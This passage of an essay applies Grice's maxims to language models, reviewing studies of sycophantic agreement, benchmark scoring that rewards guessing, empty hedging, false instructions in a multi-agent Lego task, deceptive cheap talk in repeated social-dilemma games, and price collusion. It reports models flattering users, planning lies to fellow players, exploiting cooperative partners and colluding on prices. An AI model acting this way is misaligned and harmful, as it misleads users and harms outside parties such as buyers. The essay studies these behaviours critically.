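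Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. A developer who picked the version with the best ratings would therefore reject the one that best resisted pressure. In a separate study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

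The ratings don't show that people prefer false answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a tactful version might have been both accurate and popular.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give another reason not to blame raters too quickly. In three collections of human judgements, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare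 chatbots, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. How much raters reward flattery evidently depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Even a weak preference could have a marked effect if training amplifies it, but the researchers did not test this with these data.

They also found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The adviser stayed honest because the client remembered his lies. With a user profile, the chatbot holds the memory instead, which can help it please the user but gives it no incentive to keep her trust.

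### Tests that reward guessing

Rewarding a model for results can lead it to violate Quality even when it isn't trying to please its readers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such guesses persist after pretraining largely because of how developers test models. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

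The effect on training is easy to see with the algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in another of their experiments. The model produces several answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage of

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where *r* is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that four attempts at a birthday consist of one lucky guess, two wrong dates and one "I don't know". The lucky guess has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. Training then discourages the admission exactly as much as the wrong dates.

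Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, the same ratio of stakes that kept the babysitter from saying "all" unless she was more than 90% sure. At 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3. The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.

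With a penalty of 3, the four attempts at the birthday question earn 1, −3, −3 and 0. "I don't know" now has an advantage of 0.70, so training makes it more likely. The new scoring rewards the model for following the second half of Quality. Kalai and colleagues support their proposal with this kind of reasoning rather than a training experiment. They want established tests to be scored this way, because an extra test for honesty would have little influence alongside many that reward guessing.

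### Elaborate style and empty hedges

A model can also misrepresent its evidence through style. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) takes from Grice the idea that the weight of a claim should match what the speaker knows. The study compares 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models averaged 7.1 groups of three parallel phrases per text, compared with 3.7 for the experts. They also used about twice as many expressions of "performed hesitancy", which sound cautious without specifying what is uncertain or why, such as a reflexive remark that something "remains an open question".

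Bakhshi combines these features in a score for each text:

δ = ρ × *h* / (*g* + 1)

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, *h* is the number of empty hedges per sentence and *g* is the number of genuine markers of evidence or uncertainty per sentence. The models' average score was 0.017 and the experts' was 0.009. The score doesn't measure overconfidence in the ordinary sense, since a text that exaggerated in every sentence but contained no empty hedges would score 0. It is also based only on wording, not on whether evidence supports the claims.

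The pattern it does capture violates Quantity and Manner, because the extra phrases add length but little information. Raters' preference for fluent answers could explain this pattern, much as the absence of a penalty for length explained the long codes in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment. But Bakhshi compared finished models with people, so the study cannot separate the effect of ratings from that of pretraining. The prompt, which told the models to take a position and engage honestly with uncertainty, may also have affected the hedging. Bakhshi used a language model to label the texts and did not formally check its labels against human readers' labels.

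### Where the helpfulness comes from

The most direct way to separate the effect of the reward from habits learned by imitation is to change the reward and keep the model the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B. An automated judge scored its answers against written criteria that favoured either a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the criteria favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference was small but had the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

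Ratings can also reduce errors that models learn by imitating human text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the television example, since raters can recognise a familiar myth more easily than a false claim about a product they have never seen.

The helpfulness of these models therefore depends on their rewards as well as on the language they learn. In pretraining they learn a cooperative way of speaking from the writing of people who had reasons to cooperate, and later rewards strengthen or weaken their adherence to particular maxims. Without added user profiles, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%, a range that would be surprising if learning a human language alone determined how cooperative a model is. After its training, the shopping assistant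 still answered in clear and friendly English, and so kept what Asher and Lascarides call rhetorical cooperativity, but it gave the shopper little information about whether the product had the feature.

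## Language models talking to one another

Developers now divide tasks among several language models and let them exchange messages in English. Unlike Cao and colleagues' negotiators, these models don't have to invent a code, and a developer can give them a common goal by stating it in their instructions. But a common goal does not reliably produce good communication. When goals conflict, whether the same model keeps its promises can vary from one game to the next.

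### A puzzle that no one sees whole

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested models on a building task that people have also done. The target is a structure of Lego blocks, three units wide, three deep and three layers high. Three "directors" each see one side of it. Only the "builder" can move blocks, but it can't see the target. All four are language models that see the board and share the goal of matching the target. On each of 20 turns, the directors write instructions, and the builder either follows one by placing or removing a single block or asks for clarification.

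The researchers also ran easier versions in which nothing was private. The table shows how much of the structure the models completed, in percentage points, beyond what was on the board at the start. The same model played every role.

| Who sees the target | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A builder working alone sees all of it | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| The directors and the builder all see all of it | 10.1 | 16.1 |
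| Each director sees one side | 5.8 | 6.5 |

A builder working alone nearly finished every structure, so the puzzle is within these models' abilities. Most of that progress disappeared when the builder had to work from instructions, even when everyone could see everything. The solitary builder also had a tool that suggested three legal moves based on the real target, which may explain part of the gap. Making the views private reduced progress further. This drop is about 2.6 standard errors for GPT-5.4-mini, but less than one standard error for GPT-4.1-mini, where it could be chance. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model of similar size, did no better than GPT-5.4-mini when everyone saw everything, gaining 12.8 points.

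### False statements without a motive

The directors gave many false instructions, although they had nothing to gain from them. VanderHoeven and colleagues had a language model compare directors' messages from ten games with what each director could see. The table shows how often a message named a block that was in the director's view, and how often it gave the block's correct size and layer.

| Director | Block | Size | Layer |
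|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 71.9% | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after extra training | 98.3% | 98.6% | 89.6% |

These figures depend on the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the trained Qwen model named the right layer only 48.9% of the time, and the untrained one 22.7%. With either judge, training improved accuracy, and untrained directors usually named the wrong layer.

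DialogBot was truthful because a planning algorithm calculated how each message would affect the shared reward. A language model told "you share a goal" makes no such calculation, and it can misdescribe its own view even when nothing in its situation favours deception. The directors misread the information in front of them and so made claims they lacked adequate evidence for, which broke the second half of Grice's maxim of Quality.

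The extra training used 6,201 examples that pair an instruction the builder acted on with one it passed over. Rewarding a speaker for being followed worked better here than with the shopping assistant because the builder in those examples used a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the structure, so it usually passed over confident but wrong instructions. But more accurate directors did not reliably finish more of the structure. VanderHoeven and colleagues report that some training methods often slowed the team down, and that the gains from the best one were fragile.

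### The maxims as conditions on an instruction

The same paper turns the four maxims into conditions that an instruction either meets or fails. Let *U* be the set of statements in an instruction, *D* the facts the director knows about one side of the target, and *W* the facts already true of the board.

- Quality requires every statement in *U* to be in *D*.
- Relation requires at least one statement in *U* not to be in *W* yet.
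- Quantity and Manner require |*U* ∩ *D*| / |*U* ∪ (*D* \ *W*)| to equal 1.

The fraction is the number of true claims in the instruction divided by the number of claims the director made or still needed to make. Suppose four facts about the director's side are missing from the board. An instruction that states all four scores 4/4. If it also includes a false claim, it scores 4/5, and if it states only one of the four facts, it scores 1/4.

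VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction is "fully actionable" exactly when it follows all four maxims. This follows almost directly from their definition of "fully actionable", which lists nearly the same conditions. Their formula for Quantity also suits the task badly. The builder moves one block per turn, so naming one block at a time seems sensible, but a director scores higher by listing everything. In the experiments, they count two instructions in one message as a breach of Manner, although two true instructions score higher than one on the formula.

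The formal account is more useful for predicting when a better listener will help. A false or irrelevant instruction points to no correct move, so even a perfect listener can find one only by luck. If the instruction is only vague, incomplete or padded, a correct move exists, and a better listener is more likely to find it.

### What a better listener can recover

The irrelevant instructions fit this prediction well. When one side of the structure is already complete, its director has nothing useful to add, but sometimes gives an instruction anyway. With GPT-5.4-mini as the builder, 82.1% of moves succeeded when it followed a different director and 65.1% when it followed the irrelevant instruction. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rates were 73.1% and 48.1%. The builder chose whom to follow, so the two groups of moves may also differ in other ways.

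Messages with two instructions barely reduced the builders' success. Success rates were reported only for removals, where both builders succeeded at least 98% of the time whether or not the message was ambiguous in this way.

The evidence for Quantity is thin. The researchers used message length as a proxy for saying too much. Messages from the untrained Qwen model ran to as many as 601 words, while those from GPT-5.4-mini never exceeded 44. But across all directors, length had no detectable relation to the correctness of the resulting move, and with the weaker builder, longer messages were associated with slightly fewer failed moves. Length alone is a poor measure of this maxim because a short message may leave out what the builder needs, and a long one may make it hard to find.

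More accurate messages led to more correct moves, though the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.07. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that breaches of Quality do the most damage, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. They rank the maxims by statistical significance, which depends on the number of moves as well as the size of the effect. Judged by effect size, irrelevant instructions did the clearest damage, lowering success by 17 to 25 percentage points.

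A stronger listener mainly reduced the share of turns that ended in an illegal move or a request for clarification, from 23.0% with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder to 9.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. The share of turns with the highest correctness scores hardly changed, at 24.7% and 25.8%. GPT-5.4-mini was better at turning instructions into legal moves but little better at making the right ones, since a false instruction can still be easy to follow.

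People deal with this by asking questions. In a recording of people doing the puzzle, the participants disagreed over whether a block was yellow or green. The builder kept asking until a director settled which block was meant, and only then removed one.

The researchers also told the builder to interpret messages pragmatically, using the maxims to ask which director was most informative and whether anything was misleading, off the subject or unclear. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, this raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when the builder had the tool for comparing instructions, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Without the tool, when the builder had only the directors' words to go on, progress fell from 1.4 points to −0.1, so the team undid slightly more than it built. The tool gives the builder information as well as a method, because it estimates how far an instruction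 would advance the target.

### An agent that checks instructions against the maxims

Explicit norms worked much better in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025). Its agent, based on GPT-4, helps a person reach a gem in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. Before answering an instruction, the agent decides whether it breaks a maxim. A request for a green key breaks Quality if the grid has no green key, and "Can you dance?" breaks Relation. "Unlock a red door" breaks Manner if the grid has two identical red doors. The agent fills small gaps itself and asks the person about the rest, offering a few options.

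The two agents responded differently to "Can you pass me the red keys?" on a grid with three red keys and a gem behind two red doors. The agent with norms noticed that the request didn't specify how many keys, worked out that the person needed two, and fetched the nearest two, while the agent without norms fetched one.

Saad and colleagues gave both versions the same 55 instructions on 25 grids. Twenty of the instructions were clear, and the other 35 were incomplete, invalid, irrelevant or ambiguous.

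| | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Relevance of the response | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Clarity of the response | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Average length in characters | 228 | 401 |

The agent correctly identified the breach, or its absence, in 52 of the 55 cases. In the other three, it mistook clear instructions for incomplete ones.

The gain of about 20 points in correct actions is large and too consistent to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The version with norms also had an extra step for reasoning about the instruction before responding, and 14 worked examples of how to do so. A checklist unrelated to Grice might have helped too. The agent's output may have shortened less than reported, since it wrote its assessment of the norms in a separate field that the count seems to leave out. The first author also scored the responses, which matters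 most for the ratings of relevance and clarity.

The contrast with the Lego builder probably comes more from what each listener can see than from the norms. Saad and colleagues' agent sees the whole grid and can check that no green key exists. The builder can't see a director's side of the target, so a false instruction looks the same as a true one. Reasoning about the maxims helps a listener notice a problem with a message only if the listener has something to check the message against.

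### Announcing a move before making it

In the Lego puzzle, breaches of Quality were errors, but they can also benefit the speaker. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played six games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In every round, each model first wrote a private plan stating the move it intended to make and the move it would announce. The models then announced their moves in turn, seeing any earlier announcements, and finally chose their moves. The announcements were cheap talk, since nothing obliged a model to do what it had said.

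In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games, five people split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a cheap meal or an expensive one. Because the others pay most of the difference, each does better by ordering the expensive meal. If all five do so, each earns 2, but they would each earn 3 if they all ordered the cheap meal.

For each model, the table gives one game in which it often broke its announcements and one in which it rarely did. In each game, all five players were copies of the same model.

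| Model | Often broken | Rarely broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% | Weakest Link, 15.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | El Farol Bar, 98.6% | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% | Weakest Link, 0% |

Part of this pattern fits the theory of cheap talk. In Weakest Link, every player's reward depends on the lowest effort, and effort above that level is wasted. A player who misleads the others about its effort is likely to suffer for it, much as Sally did in her first game. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player always wants the others to order the cheap meal and then gains by ordering the expensive one. Copies of GPT-5.2 did this in every round, earned 2 each and rated their trust in one another at 1.0 to 1.2 out of 5.

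Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma fits no theory of self-interest. It broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. The group earned 2.99 on average, close to the maximum, and nobody lost by the false announcements. But the players could have learned little from them, because a player that nearly always says "expensive" and nearly always orders the cheap meal doesn't help the others tell one round from the next. In that respect, this group was babbling as much as the GPT-5.2 group, and it earned more only because its players ordered differently.

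### Broken promises and lies

A player that breaks its announcement has not always violated Quality. It may honestly intend to volunteer, then change its mind after hearing two others offer. The private plans distinguish this from a lie, because a player that plans to announce one move and make another is planning to deceive.

In the games where models broke their announcements most often, they had planned more than 90% of the breaks by this test. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where at least one player has to accept a loss to save the group from a worse one. It broke about 29% of its announcements there but had planned only 4.5% of those breaks. If only planned breaks count as lies, about 1% of its announcements in that game were lies.

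Shi and colleagues point out that a model's plan is also text it produces, and may not reflect the process that leads to its move. The experiment may also encourage deception, because the prompt asks the model for its intended move and its planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two could differ.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives some reason to take this seriously. It used one-shot versions of the same six games with nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, and the rate was nearly the same in groups of three and groups of five. Most models' written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

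However, the researchers wrote the announcements. Each model was told what it had supposedly promised and then chose a move, so the 56.6% measures how often models break a promise that someone else made for them. It is weak evidence about Quality, which concerns what speakers choose to say. Some of the broken promises also did no harm. In the El Farol Bar game, the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go, so when everyone has promised to attend, a player who stays home makes the evening better for the others too.

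### What repetition changed

The players in *When Agents Lie* met for ten rounds. After each round, they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. They had these scores in view when they planned the next round. In the theory of repeated games, the prospect of losing a partner's trust kept the adviser honest, and it sometimes had the same effect among the models.

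| Model and game | Broken announcements at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 97–100% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Public Goods | 83–91% | 83–91% |
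| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude player broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. The players' average trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over that game and from 1.00 to 4.19 over Public Goods. The models' weights don't change during play, so any such adjustment has to come from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

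Players' announcements can become more honest without the players cooperating more. In Public Goods, players put tokens into a pool that benefits everyone, but each earns more by keeping its own. A player that announces it will contribute nothing, and then contributes nothing, has kept its word. The rate of broken announcements measures how reliable announcements are, so it would be zero in a group where every player did this, even though no one cooperated.

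GPT-5.2 did the opposite in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to let others volunteer once they had shown they were willing. A player can use a record of past rounds to learn whom it can trust, but also whom it can exploit. Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators did something similar when they could tell which partner was generous.

Earlier models could be less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play two-player, two-move games over a fixed number of rounds. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience. This is the grim trigger that the client used against the adviser, and one misunderstanding is enough for it to leave both players worse off for the rest of the game. The Claude groups recovered even though everyone broke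 their word in the first round. The games and the chance to talk also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more forgiving in general.

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two players of one model in a group of another. Some models treated announcements as commitments to plan around, and others treated them as cheap talk. This left one side with lower payoffs from the first round, and ten rounds of play did not close the gap. All of these players can interpret "I will order the cheap meal", but they lack a convention about how far such a sentence binds the speaker. David Lewis's theory suggests that a convention needs time and a common interest to form, and ten rounds of a game with conflicting interests offer little of either.

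### A true story that misleads

A listener can also draw the wrong conclusion when every sentence is true. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, wrote two detective stories to test this. The prompt states that the narrator is reliable, but the author wants to delay the solution, and so puts suspicious details where they attract attention and important ones where they don't. In the second story, for example, a man with a seemingly injured left leg walks with a crutch under his left arm, although people normally hold it on the other side. He is faking the injury, but the story never points this out.

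Models read a whole story, selected sentences as key clues, and named the people involved in the crime. The researchers ran eight models five times each on the second story and could score 37 of the 40 answers. In 31 of those, the model accused the same three innocent people, sometimes along with others. Twenty-five answers listed as a clue a sentence that casts suspicion on a character, but none listed the neighbouring sentence, which helps to clear someone.

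Only six answers listed the crutch as a clue, and all six accused the man who carried it. The answers don't show whether the clue led to the accusation or the other way round.

The count of 31 is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The second story describes two new deaths and reviews an older one, but the prompt asks who took part in the homicide without saying which. Two of the three "innocent" people are among the culprits in the first story, which deals with the older death, so a model that named them may have been answering about that death. A model looking for the culprits may also understand an alibi but not list it as a clue, which could explain the gap between the two sentences.

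The pilot does illustrate a real difficulty. Cooperative speakers make what matters prominent, so a listener who expects cooperation will assume that prominent details are relevant. A detective writer exploits this expectation without violating the maxim of Quality, as Janet did when she told Justin that Valentino had mononucleosis. Zou and Xu have not yet analysed the human players' answers, so we don't know whether the models are easier to mislead than people.

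### Honest with one another, harmful to others

Cooperation within a group can harm everyone outside it, as when competing companies agree to keep their prices high. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each 1 to make. A hundred buyers will each pay up to 3 and go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Competition pushes the price down to about 1 and profits to almost nothing. If both sellers charge 3, each makes a profit of 100, and the buyers together pay about 200 more than they would under competition.

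One seller can announce that it will charge 3, but the other then does better by charging 2.90, which attracts all the buyers and earns a profit of 190. So the announcement is worthless if the sellers meet only once. If they meet repeatedly and a broken promise ends the arrangement for good, keeping the promise is at least as profitable as breaking it when 100/(1 − δ) is at least 190, so δ must be at least about 0.47. The adviser's honesty with his client depended on the same kind of calculation. The sellers can follow all of Grice's maxims when they talk to each other, and doing so more reliably raises the price buyers pay.

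Language models may not need to talk to one another to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let pricing agents based on language models compete in simulated markets. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although they were not told to collude and exchanged no messages. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.
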